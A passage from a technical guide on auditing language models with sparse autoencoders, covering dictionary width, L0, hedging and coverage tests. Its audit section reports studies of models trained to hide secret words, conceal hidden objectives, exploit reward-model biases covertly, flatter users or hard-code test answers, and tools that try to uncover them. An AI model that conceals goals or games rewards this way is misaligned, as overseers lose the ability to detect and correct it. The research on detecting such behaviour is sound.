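where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the width. In words, the feature must be common enough compared with all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. This guarantees very little at realistic sizes. If frequency fell with the square of a feature's rank, a dictionary 64 times as wide would be certain to recover only about 8 times as many features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more than the theorem promises.

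The researchers tested the idea on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector so that software can compare texts. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. At the usual similarity threshold of 0.7, 73% of the latents in one model's 4,096-latent dictionary and 69% in the other's had a match in all five wider dictionaries. More common latents were more likely to have a match in all five.

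These figures are compatible with the stitching results, because a wide dictionary can include most of a narrow one's latents and still consist almost entirely of other latents. About 70% of 4,096 latents is roughly 2,900, only 2% of the widest dictionary.

The two papers disagree more about general latents that split. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats, and the pet feature is active whenever the dog or cat feature is. A dictionary with only one latent for these features will learn a direction that is mostly "pet", which fires on both animals. With two latents, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can have a latent for each feature. The pet latent should therefore disappear at medium widths and return at larger ones.

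Peng and colleagues found such a case among latents for inputs that begin with the letter "a". The table shows how often the selected "a" latent fired on inputs with four openings.

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In these runs, the narrower dictionaries kept 32 latents active on each input and the widest kept 128. When the researchers raised the narrower ones to 128, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents (a low L0). If so, the auditor could wrongly blame dictionary width.

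The same thing might explain some of the results from Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 dictionaries had an L0 between 35 and 44 at every width. Testing this would take a series of dictionaries of increasing width, trained on one language model's residual stream with an L0 well above those values. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. The case for a fixed list of features would be much stronger if general latents returned at large widths and a meta-SAE could no longer divide the specific ones into meaningful parts. If wide latents kept dividing however many were allowed to fire, that would greatly strengthen the case against canonical units. Until someone runs this test, auditors of language models can't assume that a higher L0 will bring back a lost latent.

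### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow dictionaries often fail to learn general features cleanly. When a dictionary has too few latents for two correlated features, mixing some of one feature into the other's latent can reduce the dictionary's error.

One of their toy models has two features and a single latent. To make it concrete, call the features "medical text" and "drug dosage", and suppose that dosages occur only in medical text. Both have a strength of 1, and their directions are at right angles. Medical text occurs without a dosage in 30% of cases and with one in 10%. Let θ be the angle by which the latent leans from the medical direction towards the dosage direction. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction and there are no offsets, the average squared error is

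$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

The training loss is 0.10 when the latent points in the correct direction, but it is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent leans 17 degrees away. Training therefore pushes the latent away from the correct direction. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the leaning latent fires no more often than the correct one.

This can produce a false match in a coverage test. The leaning latent fires on every medical text, with a value of 0.96 when the text has no dosage and 1.25 when it has one. An auditor testing for dosages would therefore measure an AUROC of 1, even with other medical texts as hard negatives. Real activations vary more, so the effect would be weaker. Checking when the latent fires, as well as how strongly, would reveal the problem.

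When hedging affects two negatively correlated features, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. Hedging comes from the pressure to reconstruct and gets worse in narrower dictionaries, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse in wider ones.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, the new ones should take over features that were mixed into them, shifting the old latents' directions along the new ones. They subtracted the change expected along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present at 65,536, the widest they tried. In one case they added a single latent, which came to track stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction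 tracked "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets.

### The wrong L0

A dictionary can be wide enough and still mix features if its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. A dictionary trained with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. One trained with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features into all its latents. One trained with an L0 of 18 also mixed some features but still learned many correctly.

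The trained dictionary with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. An auditor who picked the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error would therefore pick the wrong one. The paper also proves, for a simplified SAE, that when the L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

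They propose a check that needs only the decoder. Mixing the same features into many latents makes the latents' directions more alike, so they average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right|.$$

This measure was lowest at the true L0 in the artificial data. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers estimate the right L0 is around 200 to 250, close to the L0 that gave the best probing scores. Most of the open dictionaries they looked up on Neuronpedia had an L0 below 100.

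This estimate seems to conflict with DeepMind's advice to use an L0 of 30 to 60 for most work with Gemma Scope 2, but it comes from a different model, and the right value may vary with layer and width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also say that the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one, because some of its curves have long flat stretches. An auditor can still compute the measure for every published L0 at one width, using a random sample of pairs if the dictionary is very wide. If the measure rises sharply at the lowest L0, a concept's absence from that dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

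### Matryoshka dictionaries

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to keep general and specific latents in one dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. Leaving out a small term that revives dead latents, the loss adds up the errors at all five sizes:

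$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

where **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. This discourages absorption. If a general "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes later, the general latent has to fire on "short", because the smallest dictionary has nothing else to supply that part of the activation.

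At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK one. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one latent for each first letter on average, where the other needed three. In exchange, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. On almost all the benchmarks, Matryoshka dictionaries improved or held steady between 4k and 65k latents, while other designs often got worse. (The benchmarks include SCR and TPP, which Chanin later found unreliable.)

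The inner dictionaries are narrow, however, which makes them prone to feature hedging, where one latent mixes correlated features. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight on the inner dictionaries' errors to balance hedging against absorption. Multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards gave better results than either ordinary SAE training or standard Matryoshka training on several tests, including sparse probing. They don't expect one setting to suit every latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will recur in another run or at another sparsity level, so an auditor with a Matryoshka dictionary still has to compare it with others.

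### Repeating the coverage test

The auditor runs the same coverage test on every published combination of width and L0 for the chosen layer, using the same concepts, examples and rule for passing. Chance matches become more common as width grows, so each dictionary needs its own shuffled-label control. The auditor then plots coverage against width on a logarithmic scale, with a separate line for each L0. Where a suite changes width and L0 together, as Qwen-Scope does, the plot can't separate their effects.

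The plot doesn't show which concepts make up each total, so the auditor also sorts them into those found at every width, only in wide dictionaries, or only in narrow ones. This invented example uses eight concepts from a medical audit and the four widths that Gemma Scope 2 offers for the residual stream. Each cell lists the L0 targets at which at least one latent passed. The table omits the target of 10 to save space.

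| Concept | 16k | 64k | 256k | 1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text | 50, 150 | 50, 150 | 50, 150 | 50, 150 |
| Allergy warnings | 50, 150 | 50, 150 | 50, 150 | 50, 150 |
| Side effects | 150 | 50, 150 | 50, 150 | 50, 150 |
| Insulin | None | None | 50, 150 | 50, 150 |
| Warfarin | None | None | 50, 150 | 50, 150 |
| Drug dosages | 50, 150 | 50, 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Units of measurement | 50, 150 | 50, 150 | None | None |
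| Expired prescriptions | None | None | None | None |
| **Coverage at L0 of 50** | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| **Coverage at L0 of 150** | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At an L0 of 50, coverage is the same at 64k and 256k, but width still affects which concepts are covered. The 256k dictionary covers insulin and warfarin, which the 64k dictionary misses, but no longer covers dosages and units of measurement.

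We find medical text and allergy warnings in every dictionary, so those results don't depend on which of these sizes the publisher chose. We find insulin and warfarin only in wide dictionaries, as we'd expect for specific and fairly rare concepts. Finding side effects also takes a wide dictionary at an L0 of 50, but not at 150, so a shortage of latents can't fully explain why narrower dictionaries miss them at 50.

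At an L0 of 50, dosages are found only in narrow dictionaries, but at 150 they are found at every width. Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern with the letter "a", and it points to a sparsity limit that is too strict. Units of measurement disappear in wider dictionaries at both L0 settings. The auditor could test whether a few latents in the 256k dictionary, such as ones for milligrams, millilitres and percentages, together detect units of measurement. If they do, the general latent has split. If not, the four tests for a missing latent can help find the cause.

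Dictionaries of different widths also come from different training runs, and the features that two runs learn overlap less as width grows. If a concept appears at 16k and 256k but not at 64k, for example, the auditor should suspect variation between runs before an effect of width. Dictionaries trained with other seeds, if the suite includes them, can help distinguish the two.

Seven of the eight concepts have a latent in at least one of the eight dictionaries, but no single dictionary covers more than six. The auditor should report the combined figure of seven only alongside a shuffled-label control that also searches all eight dictionaries. If coverage is still rising at the widest published size, as it was for Claude 3 Sonnet, the auditor should add that a wider dictionary would probably have covered more.

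## What audits with published dictionaries have found, and how other tools compare

A dictionary that covers a concept is useful only if it helps an auditor find something. Researchers test this by training a model to withhold certain information or behave badly, then asking an auditor to discover the information or behavior. Because the researchers already know the answer, they can count how often the auditor gets it right with an SAE and with other tools. Published dictionaries have helped in some of these tests, but methods that need no access to activations have usually done better.

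### Secret words in Gemma 2 9B

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gave hints about one secret word, such as "smile" or "moon", but never said it. The word didn't appear in the training conversations either, so each copy had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

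To find the word, the researchers used a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16k latents at layer 32. They asked each model for a hint, wording the request ten ways, and averaged every latent's value over each reply. Their guess was either the latent with the highest average or the top five. They had already matched each secret word to a latent by hand (two latents for "dance"), and they counted a guess as right if it included that latent.

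The comparison also included the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation to see which tokens score highest at that layer. The other methods used only the model's text. Some used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

| Method | Models solved at least once in ten attempts | Attempts that were right |
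|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Prefilling before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| Prefilling after three hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

Showing the hints to another model revealed the word in the most cases. This worked partly because good hints in this game give the word away, and the researchers doubt that it would work on a model concealing an objective. Five guesses were enough to find the word for 11 of the 20 models with the SAE and 15 with the logit lens. That difference could easily be chance.

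The dictionary had a latent for every secret word, so missing latents don't explain the SAE's failures. For nine models, the secret word's latent never reached the top five in any of the ten replies. Latents that fire on almost any text may have taken some of those places, and the researchers suggest filtering such latents out.

A real audit would also be harder, because the researchers knew the 20 words when they matched them to latents. An auditor who didn't know the words would have to rely on the latents' labels. The researchers do not report repeating the experiment with a dictionary of another width, and Gemma Scope has no dictionaries trained from a second seed.

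### Hidden knowledge and a useful control

In a follow-up, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ranked latents in a way that penalizes the ones that are always firing:

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}.$$

Here *ā* is the average value of latent *f* on the tokens the auditor selected, and *d* is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which it fires. Suppose one latent fires on half of all tokens and averages 4.0 on the selected ones, while another fires on one token in a thousand and averages 1.0. With natural logarithms, the first scores 2.8 and the second 6.9, so the rarer latent now ranks higher.

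The study used three kinds of secret. The first was the same guessing game. For the second, the researchers trained some copies of Gemma 2 9B to answer as though the user were a woman, and others as though the user were a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. For the third, they trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding, without revealing what the instructions said. They used Gemma Scope for the Gemma models and Goodfire's layer-50 dictionary for Llama.

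The auditor, a small language model, saw a conversation either alone or with information about the highest-scoring latents. On ordinary questions, the extra information raised its success rate in most settings. The same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned the secret, did not help and sometimes misled the auditor, except with the encoded instructions, which the original Llama could already partly decode.

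The control tests whether the top latents only describe the conversation, which the auditor can already read. If they did, latents from the original model should have helped just as much. Anyone auditing a fine-tuned model can run the same control if the original model's weights are available.

Another problem, discovered only after an earlier draft, was that the training data for the two Gemma settings contained no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets and made the activation-based methods unrealistically effective in the guessing game. The researchers corrected it by adding ten times as much ordinary chat data. Successful audits of small, narrowly trained test models may therefore be weak evidence that the same methods would work on models whose secrets arose in a more ordinary way.

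The researchers also asked the models for their secrets directly. With these questions, prefilling the model's reply or having it write the user's next message succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and the encoded instructions. SAEs helped less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain little trace of the secret. In the guessing game, almost no method worked with direct questions.

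However, prefilling's success depends heavily on the wording. In preliminary tests on the gender models, the success rates of ten openings ranged from 45% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers chose the best opening on separate data, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose one this way.

The results come from one layer of each model. Goodfire has published no second dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, so checking the Llama result with another seed or width would require training a new one. Repeating the Gemma result at another width would be much easier.

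### AuditBench

In both of those studies, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) set a more open-ended task. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or casting doubt on AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

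The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten predictions, and it succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

The SAE tool ran 50 fixed prompts through the model and took the 50 strongest latents at each token from Goodfire's dictionary. The raw list was too long and noisy to use, so a language model removed latents about syntax. It also removed all the latents at any token where they had no common theme.

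| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing user messages or completing raw text, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Writing user messages, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
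| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that use activations averaged 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. This was their best result, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they averaged 3 to 4 points below chat alone.

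The SAE's best-documented success was on a model that opposed AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The tool had returned latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The model was one of 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools, including the filter for the SAE's output. If the SAE made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 0.8% of the time on any one model, but with 56 models there were many chances for it to occur. The agent also did better on the same model with other tools than with the SAE. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two of the prompting tools, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

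Some audits with the SAE tool failed because of the agent, so a better investigator might get more from the same dictionary. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE tool found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

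Sheshadri and colleagues report results for only one dictionary seed and width, and no published dictionary would have let them try another. Their 16 runs measure how much the agent's success varies, not how much the result depends on the dictionary.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

The best-known success for SAEs in an audit came from inside a company. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it, and three succeeded. The model's dictionary was not public, so outsiders can't repeat the audit with a different seed or width.

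*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired its objective. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

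Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented study, but failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a similar result when they trained an SAE on generic text. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general, and it didn't reliably help.

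Published dictionaries have nearly always been trained without the special training data of the model being audited. Goodfire trained its Llama dictionary before the AuditBench models existed, so the dictionary can't have learned from that data. The success of three teams at Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that an outside auditor would succeed with a published dictionary.

### SAE probes and ordinary probes

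If the auditor already knows which concept to look for, the main alternative is a linear probe on the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token and another on the SAE's latents. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: the SAE classifiers did no better than those trained on raw activations, even when examples were scarce, labels were noisy or one answer was much rarer than the other.

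An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They could still make a concept easier to learn from a few examples, because a classifier that needs only one or two latents has much less to fit. This advantage did not appear in the tests with scarce examples.

Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in tests of 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. The SAE detected the concepts less well than four other methods, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning both steered the model better than raising a latent's value did.

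Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss another comparison of steering methods, this time for making Llama 3.1 8B reply in a chosen language. Editing the raw activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the equivalent edit to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to the negative results by giving SAE research a lower priority, according to Peng and colleagues. The team released Gemma Scope 2 the same year. A linear probe is the better first choice for an auditor who has labelled examples of a concept.

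### Discovery and detection

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern only half of what SAEs might be good for. In detection and steering, someone names the concept first, while discovery means finding out which concept is relevant. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on news headlines may be familiar with surprise but not know that it predicts clicks. A linear probe needs a concept to start from, whereas a dictionary provides a long list of candidates.

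Audits for hidden behaviour are a good test of this argument, because the auditor can't name the behaviour in advance. The SAE gave useful leads about the user's gender and about AI regulation, but AuditBench also included discovery tools that needed no dictionary, such as letting the model complete raw text, and these found far more. The argument explains why SAEs lose to probes at detection, but it doesn't show that they beat other discovery methods.

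In the headline research, the researchers had a number to predict for every headline, so they could rank latents by how well they predicted it. The audits lacked such a number, and AuditBench's tool instead ranked latents by how strongly they fired, which mostly reflects what the text is about.

An auditor can often create something to predict. They can collect replies in which the model behaves strangely, along with normal replies to similar prompts, and look for latents that separate the two groups. They can also run the same text through the audited model and the original and look for latents whose values differ. Both searches cover the whole dictionary, so they need the same protection against chance matches as a coverage test. AuditBench didn't include such a tool, so dictionaries may be more useful for discovery than its results suggest.

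### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list of latents. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One part, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together to minimize

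$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2,$$

where **h** is the activation, *z* is the description and AR is the reconstructor. Nothing in this loss requires the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both parts on summaries written by Claude and penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far. The finished NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance in activations.

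Anthropic published the training code for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), along with trained NLAs for several open models. According to a comment on the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the models are Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. People can try the NLAs on Neuronpedia without setting up their own hardware.

The main audit result comes from Anthropic's hidden-objective model. Agents with an NLA could discover that the model had learned about reward-model biases, even without access to its training data. An SAE trained on the same layer didn't help. Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a news report, gives success rates of 12–15% with NLAs and under 3% without them. If those figures are right, at least 85% of attempts with NLAs still failed. Agents with the NLA also didn't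 find significantly more individual biases.

The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it began as a copy of the audited model, and so had already been trained on text about the invented study. Its output may have come from that training instead of from the activation. But the earlier training probably isn't the whole explanation, because NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, although they often mentioned specific biases. If the output came only from the earlier training, it should have depended less on the layer.

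This sensitivity to the layer is also a problem for outsiders, who have to use the layer the publisher chose. If they audit a fine-tuned model, an NLA made for the original model also doesn't reflect the fine-tuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model but that they haven't studied this carefully. The AuditBench models would be a good test, since they are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

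NLAs also produce false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's output included the false claim that the text named a particular source. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, and an auditor has no similar way to check a claim about what the model believes.

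A description can also leave out something important. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The researchers applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each reply, and it detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. An NLA also has no fixed list of latents, so an auditor can't search them exhaustively or compute coverage from them.

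The method also takes a lot of compute. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation requires about 5 million tokens. An SAE can process the same conversation with a few matrix operations per token.

NLAs are therefore most useful for suggesting explanations that the auditor tests in another way. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, its NLA's output suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can test an explanation by changing the prompt or training a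 probe.

### Individual neurons

If most neurons are readable, auditors may not need a second model. Cammarata, of Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately, and about 7% more have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

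In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each run, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. An auditor could therefore ignore most of these neurons on a given text without losing much of what drives the model's average predictions. But a small rise in average loss, like a small reconstruction error in a dictionary, could hide the disappearance of a rare concept.

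They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, as it does for latent labels. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

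The main advantage of neurons for an audit is that everyone who downloads the model gets the same ones. The auditor doesn't have to choose a seed, width or L0, and gaps can't be due to text missing from a dictionary's training data. However, the neurons' descriptions can still vary with the agent that writes them, and the auditor has to set the minimum activation that counts.

It isn't yet clear how well neurons work in an audit. Tigges and colleagues tested how well their descriptions predict and reproduce neurons' behaviour, and those scores can't be compared with AuditBench's success rates. A direct comparison should be possible, because Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of Qwen 3 14B with their 14 hidden behaviours. An auditor could describe that model's neurons, give the descriptions to the same agent, and see whether it finds more than it does by chatting.

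## Wording a finding so that it claims no more than the tests support

An auditor who finds a latent that fires on drug dosages could claim that the dictionary has a latent for dosages, that the latent predicts dosing errors, or that the latent makes the model warn about overdoses, and each claim needs different evidence.

### Evidence for four kinds of claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues sort the evidence for four kinds of claim into three levels. This table applies their levels to the dosage latent.

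| Claim about the latent | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It means "drug dosage" | The label fits a selection of texts on which it fires | The label predicts when it fires on unseen texts, with and without dosages | The label also survives near misses and counterexamples, and doesn't fit similar latents equally well |
| It predicts dosing errors | A correlation in the data used to find it | Good predictions on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Good predictions on other kinds of text, a baseline with the same labels, and checks for leaked data and confounders |
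| It plays a part in how the model checks doses | It fires when the model checks doses, or an edit without controls changes the answer | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error, texts that differ only in the relevant meaning, and tests of other pathways |
| It can control dose warnings | A few chosen successes | An improvement over a baseline, with effects on other abilities measured | Baselines chosen with equal care, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

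*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether latents associated with a particular next token also affect the model's prediction of that token. The researchers trained dictionaries on two small Pythia models and picked the latents with the strongest associations. They then switched off each latent on new text and checked whether the model got worse at predicting that token in particular. It did for 45% of the 405 latents they could test, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. The association was useful evidence, but the test didn't support a causal claim for more than half of these latents.

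A latent's activity can also be a poor guide to the direction of its effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*) switched off single latents in four pairs of models and dictionaries to see whether the answer became more or less likely. Linear probes fitted to the latents' activity predicted the direction correctly in only 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the activation, were right in 91–97%. The probes probably did worse than guessing because they read only the last token, so they predicted no change for latents that fire only on earlier ones.

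In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked latent for the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

A causal claim should also name the prompts and the measure of behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interventions support claims about how an edit affects a measure of behaviour over a set of prompts. The size of the effect can depend heavily on the prompts. In an experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, strengthening a group of sentiment latents in Gemma 2 2B raised a classification score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

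### Changing one latent and nothing else

To measure the effect of a latent alone, the auditor has to leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Let **f** be the latents' values before the edit and **f**′ their values after it. The auditor decodes the new values and adds the reconstruction error back:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}' + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{f}' - \mathbf{f}).$$

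If only latent *i* changes, the edit adds (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)**d**ᵢ to the original activation.

As the French court ruling example showed, leaving out the error would mix the latent's effect with the damage from imperfect reconstruction. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reports that this damage is large in GPT-2 small, where replacing residual-stream activations with their reconstructions shifted the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes of the same size. Random changes may be too mild a comparison, because most random directions may have little effect on the model's predictions, but the damage would distort the result either way.

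The auditor can check the code with a null edit, which sets **f**′ equal to **f** and should leave the output unchanged. The sign is also worth checking. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test on an artificial model in which a bug produced a steering effect of exactly 0.0. The latent's direction was opposite to the feature's, so the code pushed the activation the wrong way.

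Two edits that both keep the reconstruction error can still give different results. The method in *Qwen-Scope* adds a fixed multiple of the latent's direction to the activation. Clamping instead sets the latent to a fixed value, so it changes the activation more where the latent was inactive. *AxBench* (2025) found that clamping steered models less well on average. An auditor who writes only that they "steered the latent" leaves out a detail that affects the result.

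Even a clean edit can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical version of Makelov and colleagues' counterexample. In it, a model's output is the sum of the second and third numbers in its activation. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. Copying A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1.

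The edit reproduces A's output exactly, but through the second number, which was 0 for both inputs. The third number, which caused the original difference, hasn't changed. The auditor can say that the edit changes the answer, but not that the model normally uses this direction.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list four assumptions that SAE researchers often leave unstated: the dictionary recovers the model's own features, its latents can't be divided further, each latent tracks one concept, and together the latents capture everything that matters. Dictionaries differ across seeds and widths, which gives good reason to doubt most of these assumptions. An auditor can claim that changing a named latent had a measured effect on a stated set of prompts without relying on any of them.

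### Positive and negative findings

A single dictionary can be enough to support a positive finding. Suppose a latent distinguishes dosages from similar-looking text in held-out examples, and switching it off changes the model's answers about doses much more than switching off random latents does. Both results hold regardless of what other dictionaries contain, and anyone can download the dictionary and check them. The switching-off test is necessary only for a claim about the model's behaviour.

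A finding about one latent may not hold for a matching latent in another dictionary. Li found that in image models, switching off matched latents often has different effects. To predict whether the effects will agree, an auditor with both dictionaries can compare what the two latents add to the activation, without running the later layers. In Li's main test, this prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs.

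Negative findings need more evidence, because a search can fail for many reasons that have nothing to do with the model. The evidence also depends on what the auditor says is missing:

| Negative statement | What it needs |
|---|---|
| No latent in this dictionary passed the test for the concept | One search, with enough examples to find a latent if there is one |
| Dictionaries with these settings rarely learn a latent for it | Many seeds, since three misses leave up to a 63% chance that the next run succeeds |
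| Dictionaries of these sizes tend to miss it | Several widths and L0 values, with more than one seed for each |
| A linear probe can't read it at this layer | A failed probe on the raw activations, and a successful one for a similar concept with as many examples |

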